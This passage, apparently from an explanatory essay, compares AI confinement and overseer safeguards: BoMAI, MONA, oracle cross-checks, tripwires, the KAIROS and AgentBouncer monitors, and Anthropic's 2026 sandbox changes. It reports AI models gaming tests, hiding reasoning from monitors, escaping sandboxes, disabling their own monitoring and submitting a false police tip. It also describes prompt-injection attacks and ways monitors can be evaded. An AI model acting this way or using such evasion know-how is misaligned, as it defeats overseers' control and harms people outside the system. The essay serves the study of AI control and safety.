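The theorem also gives no definite guarantee for the early episodes. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn very quickly that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside to make plans there, but they acknowledge that the argument is informal.

An AI without outside ambitions may still give bad answers. BoMAI has an incentive to convince the operator, and a correct answer helps it do so only to the extent that the operator can recognise one. Cohen and colleagues think people could deal with this by trial and error. They worry more that BoMAI might threaten damage outside the box to get a high reward, but they argue that the operator would have to carry out the threat and could do nothing instead. This argument does not cover ordinary mistakes in BoMAI's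 advice, because people ask for advice in order to act on it.

BoMAI's guarantee doesn't carry over to an agent like the one in version B. The agent's commands change the outside world during the episode, and its reward normally depends on those changes. Ending the episode after each command wouldn't help if the company waited to see the result before giving the reward.

### Giving the reward before seeing the result

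An overseer can, however, use the same order of events as BoMAI, which fixes the reward before the outside world can affect it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar training method for an agent that acts. The AI learns only from the reward for its current step. To make it plan ahead, an overseer adds a rating of how useful the action looks for the future, without seeing what the action leads to.

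Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to control its current situation and its current rating, but not later situations or rewards. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests, so its measured score was high even though its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the measured score was lower and the code was better.

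In the repair job, the engineer would rate the change to the rounding rule on the 3rd, and the bills that went out on the 30th would not affect that rating. The AI would then have no reason to make a change whose reward depended on a later effect the engineer hadn't foreseen. But it could still gain from a single bad command that looked good, or from misleading the engineer about a command. It also wouldn't learn good strategies the engineer couldn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

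MONA removes one reason for the AI to cause harm but doesn't block any actions, whereas BoMAI's room physically prevents the AI from acting outside it during the episode. The old incentive can return if the company adjusts its ratings once it sees the bills, as Farquhar and colleagues found when they let approval depend on outcomes.

### Asking several AIs

Another safeguard for oracles is to put the same question to several slightly different ones that can't communicate. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a lie would work only if they all happened to tell the same one. If there were 1,000 believable lies and two oracles each chose one at random, their lies would match one time in 1,000. With three oracles, all three lies would match one time in a million.

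Real oracles might not choose at random. If one lie is more obvious than the rest, oracles with similar training may well choose it without communicating. The paper therefore suggests using oracles that are quite different, with motives unknown to one another. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, suggests giving them different algorithms or starting rules and having a simpler program raise an alarm when one answer is far from the others. Turchin compares this to the duplicate computers in space probes, but those protect against faults, whereas oracles may try to predict each other's answers.

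Only one AI can repair the live server at a time. Several could propose the next command, and the overseer could compare the proposals before running one, but honest AIs would often propose different commands. If five commands were equally sensible, two honest AIs choosing among them at random would agree only one time in five. It would be more practical for one AI to propose a command and for the others to answer a factual question about it, such as whether it could delete an invoice. The others would then act as oracles, so the original argument would apply to them.

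*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also recommends checking a random selection of answers, chosen after the oracle has given them so that it can't prepare for the check. If 1,000 checked answers contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. But an oracle that lied once in 10,000 answers would pass such a check about nine times in ten. A company can audit an agent's past commands in the same way, but those commands have already taken effect, whereas the company can leave an oracle's answers unused until the check is complete.

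### Tripwires, resets and logs

Babcock and colleagues distinguish technical tripwires, which monitor how a program runs, from semantic tripwires, which examine the content of its thoughts or plans. A technical tripwire might detect that the AI had changed its own code, while a semantic one might detect that it was planning to deceive its developers. In 2017 they thought it was too early to design semantic tripwires, because most of the algorithms didn't exist yet. Many language models now write out their reasoning in words, which a semantic tripwire could examine.

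Training can make that reasoning less informative. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model judged simulated loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for references to the applicant's nationality. After ordinary training, the model still used nationality in its decisions, but the monitor no longer detected it. A semantic tripwire is therefore probably more reliable if the AI has never been rewarded for avoiding it.

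Any tripwire also has to be out of the AI's reach, and people have to act when it goes off. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may disable one that seems to give false alarms. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* discusses tripwires that use bait, such as extra computing resources that the AI is forbidden to touch. According to the paper, bait is likely to be useful early in development but almost useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise the trap.

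A tripwire can monitor a connected agent as easily as a boxed AI, but stopping the agent may do damage. If the AI in version B is halfway through updating customer records, an abrupt stop may leave some of them wrong. The tripwire must therefore safely finish or undo the current step, which is rarely a concern when everything in the box is disposable.

Resets carry over less well. Turchin would clear the AI's memory between tasks so that it couldn't plan long-term strategies. This assumes the AI has nowhere else to keep a plan. A team can wipe a boxed machine completely, but a live server has to keep the results of the AI's work, so the AI might find notes it left earlier in a file or in the code. Clearing its memory would still make long-term plans harder to continue, but the AI would have to relearn the server for every repair.

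Turchin would also send a continuous record of the AI's reasoning to a remote store where nobody can change it. This safeguard carries over fully and may be easier to use with an overseer than with a box. Sending records out of a box requires a channel that the designers have to protect, while the AI in version B is already connected to the outside. A log lets people find out what happened, though it doesn't prevent harm. Anthropic, for example, discovered its three incidents by going back through old test runs.

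### Several independent layers

Turchin arranges more than 50 safeguards in four levels, modelled on a nuclear power station. The first is a design that is safe in itself. The second limits the AI's abilities and shuts it down at the first sign that it is turning against its owners. The third is isolation, and the fourth is a set of last-resort ways to stop an AI that has already escaped. If each level has a one in ten chance of failing, and these chances multiply as they do for the barriers of a box, the chance that all four fail is one in 10,000. Turchin gives isolation alone perhaps a 10 per cent chance of stopping a malevolent AI.

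A weakness shared by all the levels can easily outweigh the benefit of having several. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a single cause, such as an AI far more capable than the designers expected, defeats all four levels. The total chance of failure is then just over 1 per cent, about 100 times the original figure. Turchin acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful AI might get through or around every level.

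Layers of oversight can share weaknesses too. In Anthropic's permission experiment with Claude Code, the published counts imply that testers refused only 5.2 per cent of the dangerous commands that the automatic overseer missed, compared with 14.6 per cent of those it blocked. Using several overseers still makes sense, but the company should measure how often they fail together before multiplying their failure rates to estimate the combined rate.

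Turchin's other main recommendation, using a powerful AI only a limited number of times, suits an oracle much better than an agent. If each use had a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, there would be about a 90 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a disaster. A thousand answers might be enough to solve a valuable problem. But if each command counted as a use, an agent that ran 36 commands per repair would reach 1,000 uses during its 28th repair.

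### What a box can borrow from an overseer

An overseer's safeguards are often easier to carry over to a box, because any useful box already has an opening where a person or program decides what may leave. The simplest one to carry over is refusal by default. If the check on a patch crashes or the engineer is away, the patch stays in the box. Turchin applies the same idea to inputs, using a simple program that can reject any goal that isn't on an approved list or ask the user to reword it. Turchin also suggests a switch that turns the AI off unless people confirm, perhaps every hour, that it may continue. Needless refusals usually do less harm in a box than on a live server, because delaying a patch by a day doesn't interrupt the service.

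A box could also use a learned Blocker like the one in the Atari experiments, trained on engineers' decisions about earlier patches. Suppose an engineer needs 20 minutes to judge a patch, one patch in 100 is harmful, and the Blocker needs 120 harmful examples, as it did in Pong. By the formula of Saunders and colleagues, the engineers would have to spend 4,000 hours judging patches. Planting faults in half of the patches would cut this to 80 hours, but the Blocker might learn to recognise the planted faults and miss the AI's own. Patches also vary far more than positions in Pong, so 120 examples would probably not be enough. The box makes the training safer, because nobody has to install the harmful patches.

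The third thing to borrow is a named reviewer for each output. An overseer decides on one action at a time, so a company can record who allowed what. A gatekeeper may talk to an AI for weeks without making a separate decision until the one that releases it. If an engineer has to sign off on every patch, the company can trace a bad patch to a particular approval and check that engineer's other approvals. The engineer also has far less to review than in version B, with one patch per repair instead of 36 commands.

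Turchin would require a group to make the decision to release the AI, with other people supervising the operators and a delay that gives everyone time to think. This follows the example of aviation, where pilots make several mistakes an hour, but a second pilot and other protections catch them. A group adds less protection if all its members have heard the same arguments from the same AI. People who share a decision may also rely on one another to be careful, so each patch should still have one person responsible for it.

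| Safeguard | What it relies on | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| **From boxes to overseers** | | |
| Reward only for unread answers | The outcome is measurable even though the answer has no effect | Partly, if commands can run in a realistic copy |
| Short list of answers | People have checked every item and every combination | Partly: it works for single actions but not for long sequences |
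| Score before the next step | Later events can't change the reward | Partly, through training on approval |
| BoMAI's sealed room | The AI can't affect the outside until its rewards are fixed | No |
| Agreement among several AIs | They won't all choose the same lie | Partly: it works for factual questions about an action |
| Random checks afterwards | The AI can't predict which outputs people will check | Partly, because the actions have already taken effect |
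| Tripwires | The AI can't reach them, and people respond | Fully, if the agent has a safe way to stop |
| Resets between tasks | The AI has nowhere else to keep a plan | Partly, because the live system keeps its changes |
| Protected logs | Nobody can alter the record, and someone reads it | Fully |
| Independent layers | The layers don't share a weakness | Fully, with the same risk of shared weaknesses |
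| A limited number of uses | A few uses are enough to be valuable | No, for an agent that takes many steps |
| **From overseers to boxes** | | |
| Refusal by default | A needless refusal costs little | Fully |
| Learned blocking | Past examples resemble future harms | Partly, because written output varies so much |
| A named reviewer for each output | The reviewer has time to judge and can recognise harm | Fully |

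## What happens when a box and an overseer are used together?

In version C of the repair job, the AI works on an isolated machine and an overseer checks what it proposes to do there. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) built and tested such a combination for coding agents. The agent runs in a small virtual machine. A single monitor on the real computer handles everything the agent tries to change or send outside the virtual machine, and can release it, refuse it or hold it for later.

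The monitor checks the agent only when the agent reads or changes a file in the user's working folder, or exchanges data over the network, whereas the overseer in version C checks every command. The agent can run programs and fill its own disk unwatched, because all of that stays inside the virtual machine. The monitor records what the agent receives and uses that record to judge what the agent later tries to change or send.

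Hempel and colleagues designed the system mainly to defend against prompt injection. An agent that follows a stranger's instructions in a web page can do harm using only the files and connections its user gave it, so a sandbox alone won't prevent that harm.

### Confinement and authorization

The design separates two jobs. Confinement means that the agent's effects leave the virtual machine only through the monitor, and only once the monitor releases them. Authorization means deciding which effects to release. ("Confinement" here covers changes and messages of every kind, whereas Lampson's confinement problem was about leaks.)

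Confinement gives three guarantees:

1. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
3. Nobody outside ever sees an effect that the monitor refuses.

The three guarantees hold even if the agent is hostile, whether the cause is an injected instruction, bad training or a mistake. They are weaker than they may sound, because a monitor that released everything at once would satisfy all of them.

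A monitor at the edge of the machine is unlikely to miss an action, because tool calls, typed commands and scripts the agent wrote all reach it as file operations or network requests. An overseer that checks tool calls covers only the actions the agent declares. But a tool call such as "cancel booking 123" is easier to judge than a request to some web address, so a company can write fewer of its rules in terms of file operations and network requests.

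Authorization starts with a written policy, which puts up to three questions to each effect:

1. Does a rule forbid it? If so, the monitor refuses it.
2. Do the values that steer it, such as the recipient or the command it runs, come from a trusted source?
3. May the data it carries go to that destination?

If the second and third answers are both yes, the monitor releases the effect. Otherwise it passes the decision to a judge, which is a separate language model by default but could be a person. The paper calls the judge a "decision oracle", but it is an overseer, not a boxed AI that answers questions. The judge sees the user's request, what the agent has done so far and where each value came from. It can release only effects the policy has left undecided, and it can't overturn a refusal. If the judge crashes or gives an unreadable answer, the monitor refuses the effect, which follows Saltzer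 and Schroeder's advice on fail-safe defaults.

If the user in the repair job named a supplier's address in the request, a message to that address with no private data would be sent without going to the judge. The same message to an address from a log file would go to the judge. But the policy is based on where a change goes, not whether it is correct. If the user had named the billing settings as the file to repair, a wrong rounding rule could be written into that file without going to the judge.

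### Why hold an effect?

Suppose an agent setting up a software project follows a guide from the web. One step is to install a small script that runs whenever somebody saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so a monitor that blocked them all would disrupt a lot of ordinary work, but allowing them all would eventually let in a harmful one.

KAIROS holds the change instead, and the agent carries on as if the script were installed. In the paper's example, the agent then saves its work, and the script runs inside the virtual machine and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The policy blocks the attempt. The judge now has evidence that didn't exist when the agent proposed the script, so it discards the script too.

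In theory, a monitor that can delay a program's actions can enforce more rules than one that can only stop the program, but some actions can't be delayed in practice.

| Effect | What happens while the decision is open |
|---|---|
| A change to a file | The monitor applies it to a copy that only the agent can see |
| A request whose answer the agent doesn't need yet | The request waits at the edge, and the agent gets a stand-in reply |
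| A request for information that the agent needs | Nothing: the judge has to decide before the request goes out |

Anything the agent does after an effect is held may depend on that effect, so the monitor accepts or discards the effect and everything after it as a group. The prototype can keep only one such group open at a time. Discarding a group restores the files but not the agent's memory, so the agent may still believe it sent a message nobody received. The monitor therefore tells the agent what was refused and that the rest of its task continues.

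A hold also has to end by the time the task does. It would help with the rounding rule only if the agent happened to run a trial billing before finishing. If the first bills go out on the 30th, the monitor has to release the change weeks before the evidence arrives.

### What the tests measured

Hempel and colleagues' main test was AgentDojo, a standard collection of simulated office tasks. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases in which an attacker has planted an instruction in the material the agent reads. The attack succeeds if the agent carries it out. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, served as both the agent and the judge. The researchers also tested two earlier defences, Progent and CaMeL, which restrict the agent from within the software that runs it.

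| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks done, no attack | Tasks done, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| KAIROS, strict version | No measurable change from KAIROS | 42.7% | 34.7% |

With no attack, the agent did slightly better with KAIROS than without it, but the difference is about two tasks out of 97 and the researchers ran each version only once, so it is safer to conclude that the monitor did not hurt the agent's performance on these tasks. The gain under attack is larger. A plausible explanation is that an undefended agent that follows a planted instruction often abandons its real task, whereas KAIROS blocks the planted action and tells the agent to continue.

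The strict version refuses everything the policy can't approve by itself. It stopped attacks about equally well but completed half as many tasks, so the written policy provided most of the security, while the judge and holding together restored the lost usefulness. Because the researchers switched off both at once, their comparison doesn't show how much holding adds to a judge that has to answer immediately. The best support for holding's added value is still the argument from the script.

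Hempel and colleagues rank the defences by multiplying the share of tasks the agent completes when it isn't under attack by the share of attacks that fail. KAIROS scores 82.8 (85.1 × 0.973), and the undefended agent scores 43.8. The strict version could score at most 42.7, even if it stopped every attack, so it would rank below no defence. That ranking might suit someone whose agent sorts email, but a company whose agent can reach real invoices would probably prefer the strict version to no defence, and perhaps CaMeL to KAIROS.

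When there was no attack, the policy settled 83 per cent of effects by itself and left the other 17 per cent to the judge. This would matter a good deal if the judge were a person, because people quickly stop reading approval requests. Someone who stays attentive for 50 requests could cover about 300 effects instead of 50. But the judge refused only one effect in these runs, so a person in its place would approve nearly everything and would still have trouble staying alert.

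Results were worse on two harder tests. AgentDyn uses 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent finds out what to do as it goes along. Attacks succeeded 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 37.8 per cent for an undefended agent, but under attack the agent completed only 37.1 per cent of its tasks instead of 55.5. Holding effects caused part of this drop. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90 per cent of their usual success, and tasks that continued past two or more kept 62 per cent. In AutoDojo, an AI rewrites each planted instruction over six rounds to try to beat the defence, and 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4 per cent with no defence. The attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked, so a better-informed one would presumably succeed more often.

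The researchers also varied the size of the agent and the judge on a set of banking tasks. A small judge lowered the combined score by 10.7 to 12.5 points for the two smaller agents but not for the largest, and every pairing did better than no defence. This fits Wachowiak and colleagues' finding that a weaker model can give useful warnings about a stronger one. In both cases, though, the stronger model wasn't trying to mislead the weaker one.

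### What KAIROS takes for granted

All three test collections simulate their tools inside one program, so the agent had no virtual machine to escape from. The figures measure how well the policy and the judge chose. The evidence for confinement is an argument from the design and measurements showing that the real version is fast enough to use, at about two milliseconds per file operation.

That argument leaves out the oldest objections to boxing. Hempel and colleagues set aside escape from the virtual machine, although Babcock and colleagues found recent critical flaws in every major virtual machine product, and OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment in July 2026. They also set aside covert channels and harm that the agent does through its written answer alone. The last is Vinge's "helpful advice". The monitor lets the agent's answer through to the user, so KAIROS offers no protection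 if the agent wrongly writes that the patch is safe.

A further assumption, that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise values, matters more for an AI with goals of its own. The monitor tells where a value came from by comparing it with what the agent has read, which works only if the agent hasn't disguised it. Against an agent that does disguise values, Hempel and colleagues claim only confinement. All the agent's effects would still pass through the monitor, but the monitor might release the wrong ones. The 2.7 per cent therefore applies to an honest agent that strangers have misled, not to a deceptive one.

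It would also be a mistake to multiply the failure rates of the virtual machine and the monitor, as one does for nested barriers. A harmful effect gets out if the monitor wrongly releases it or if the agent gets round the virtual machine, so a single failure is enough. Suppose that an AI tries both, that the virtual machine fails one time in 100 and that the monitor is wrong three times in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one attempt works is

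1 − 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 4.0%

If both layers had to fail, the chance would be 0.01 × 0.03, or 0.03 per cent. These figures are invented, but the difference of more than a hundredfold comes from how the layers are arranged. In KAIROS, the box forces the agent to go through the monitor, and the monitor decides what may leave. The smaller figure applies only if the overseer also watches inside the box, where it can catch escape attempts that the box might not stop.

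### Checking inside the box

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or send data. A call doesn't run until AgentBouncer allows it. A fixed list decides the common cases, and a language model judges the rest by how necessary the call is for the task and how safe it is. The less necessary a call looks, the more confident the model has to be that it is safe.

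In one example, a tool that is supposed to check a patch does so, but also deletes a file that the operating system needs. An overseer that reads tool calls sees only an ordinary request and an ordinary result. Another defence in the comparison noticed the deletion and killed the program, but the file was already gone. This is Carlsmith's problem of delay on the scale of a single command. AgentBouncer blocked only the deletion, and the agent finished its work.

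In 340 attacks on agents fixing real software faults, AgentBouncer reduced the number that succeeded from 338 (99.41 per cent) to 36 (10.59 per cent). When there were no attacks, the agent completed 72.94 per cent of its tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47 per cent without it. The checks added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent to each task. Only 0.25 per cent of harmless tool calls failed, partly because programs receive a refusal as an ordinary permission error, which many of them already handle.

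Ranking the two systems by the share of attacks that still succeeded, 2.7 and 10.59 per cent, would be unfair because their tests used different agents, tasks and attacks. Without a defence, 47 per cent of attacks succeeded in one study and nearly all of them in the other. AgentBouncer's checks were tested on real programs and system calls, while KAIROS's tests were simulated.

The designs also suit different settings. AgentBouncer can only allow or block an action immediately, and it judges many actions that KAIROS would ignore because they affect only a disposable machine. The extra checking is worthwhile on a developer's own computer, where deletions are permanent. To save time, AgentBouncer also reuses earlier decisions for the rest of a run, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of. Its judge reads the agent's stated reason for each action, which Anthropic chose to hide from its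 own automatic overseer. Joos and Pradel assume that the agent may be manipulated or mistaken but isn't malicious, so their assumption doesn't cover an agent that writes its reasons to win approval.

Even an overseer of system calls needs a barrier around itself. In Joos and Pradel's tests, the untrusted tools ran in a separate container from which they couldn't change or switch off the checks. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, by Taneja and Weber (2026) of the company Pheo, describes a gate that sorts each command into one of 33 classes by fixed rules. When an agent followed 53 sets of published instructions, it tried a restricted action in 23 cases, and the gate stopped all 23. But the gate runs on the same computer as the agent, and Taneja and Weber say that nothing protects it from the agent. They sign the gate's records so that later changes can be detected, which helps an investigator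 but doesn't keep the gate running.

Taneja and Weber also worked out how much evidence should be required before a gate allows a type of action without approval. Some systems do this after ten approvals without a problem. But if the true failure rate were 25.9 per cent, ten clean results in a row would happen one time in twenty, since 0.741¹⁰ is about 0.05. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 300 clean results. Few users would answer 300 questions about one type of command, and Taneja and Weber expect people to switch off a control that interrupts them every time. A box avoids this problem for actions that can't reach anything valuable, because the gate can allow them without any evidence.

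### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic began combining the two methods after cybersecurity tests in which Claude models reached real systems. The models had run without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally adds before release, so when the internet connection was left open by mistake, no other safeguard was in place to stop them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the set-up of the test environment. It had monitored some risky tests as they ran, but had mostly reviewed a sample of the records afterwards.

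By the end of August, Anthropic had added an automatic overseer to its cybersecurity tests. If a model aggressively probes its sandbox, tries to leave it or unexpectedly finds an internet connection, the overseer blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation. A search through recent test records found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandboxes, but it did find mistakes in how staff had set them up. Models had used some of these mistakes, without harming anything outside the sandboxes.

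Anthropic asked the outside organisations that test its unreleased models to work in a similar way. Their sandboxes should have no internet access by default, and testers should confirm this before every test. A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the test if the model goes outside its limits. Testers should tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the second statement may be false, as it was in the earlier incidents. A model told something false about its surroundings may explain away evidence that they are real. Testers should also check that each task can be solved, since agents often look for workarounds when a task is impossible.

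Training needs a different overseer from testing because a model in training could learn to avoid whatever the overseer detects. Anthropic therefore modified the training version to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. Human reviewers also weakened oversight by sometimes dismissing automatic monitors' warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, which left the tasks in use for too long.

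In October Anthropic returned to a stricter box by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had already done this for some of the riskiest cybersecurity tests, as Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, worked around access restrictions or submitted a form that it shouldn't have, some of them on US government agencies' websites. Anthropic considers the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents, but access is to stay off until it has confirmed that its monitoring can stop such behaviour.

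The best-known of these cases shows why a list of rules wasn't enough. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a police page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted an invented tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions had forbidden logging in, creating accounts, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

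KAIROS would have held that form, because its policy sends any unlisted destination to the judge. But the judge compares an effect with the task, and the task was to try things out on random pages, so it might well have released the tip. Holding it for longer wouldn't have helped, because nothing later in the run would have shown the tip was false. A box with no internet connection stops the tip without anyone having to understand it, but it also stops every harmless visit to a web page, so tests that depend on the live web have to wait or use copies.

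Also in October, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

### Which layer failed?

The four sets of incidents that involved outside systems differ in the state of the box and in what the overseer was doing.

| Incidents | The box | The overseer |
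|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, July | Closed, but the models got out | Raised an alert after the intrusion had begun |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, April to July | Open by mistake | Usual monitoring absent; a later review found the incidents |
| AISI's cybersecurity test, July | Open on purpose | Staff noticed unusual data transfers |
| The cases in Anthropic's October report | Open to the web on purpose, at least for the police tip | Took about two months to find the police tip |

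Only OpenAI's case is evidence that a capable model can defeat a closed box. The overseers described in the accounts were people and programs that noticed harm late, and no account describes an overseer that checked each action before it took effect. The incidents are good evidence against relying on a box alone or on a review afterwards. They provide much less evidence about how well a closed box would work with an overseer that blocks actions, the combination Anthropic adopted in response.

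The known incidents are also a poor guide to more capable systems. In a September assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that the models had stayed within the narrow aim of solving their exercises, had worked alone and had never tried to hide evidence of what they did. In some cases they tried to stop the task. A review of the records could find the incidents partly because the models hadn't tried to hide them. An AI that concealed its actions well would be missing from the table, so we can't tell from the known incidents how common such behaviour is. The assessment also offers little reassurance about motives. When the researchers altered one record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm.

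One of Anthropic's new rules for outside testers partly addresses the problem of stronger models. Before a test begins, the model itself should look for weaknesses in its sandbox and then try to escape, without an internet connection and preferably inside a second sandbox, while people watch closely. Carlsmith objected that Bob's failure to escape is weak evidence about Fred, and this rule responds by testing Fred directly. The test works as long as Fred tries his best and reports what he finds. But a model could fail on purpose to keep a way out for later, and the testers would have to distinguish a deliberate failure from a secure sandbox.
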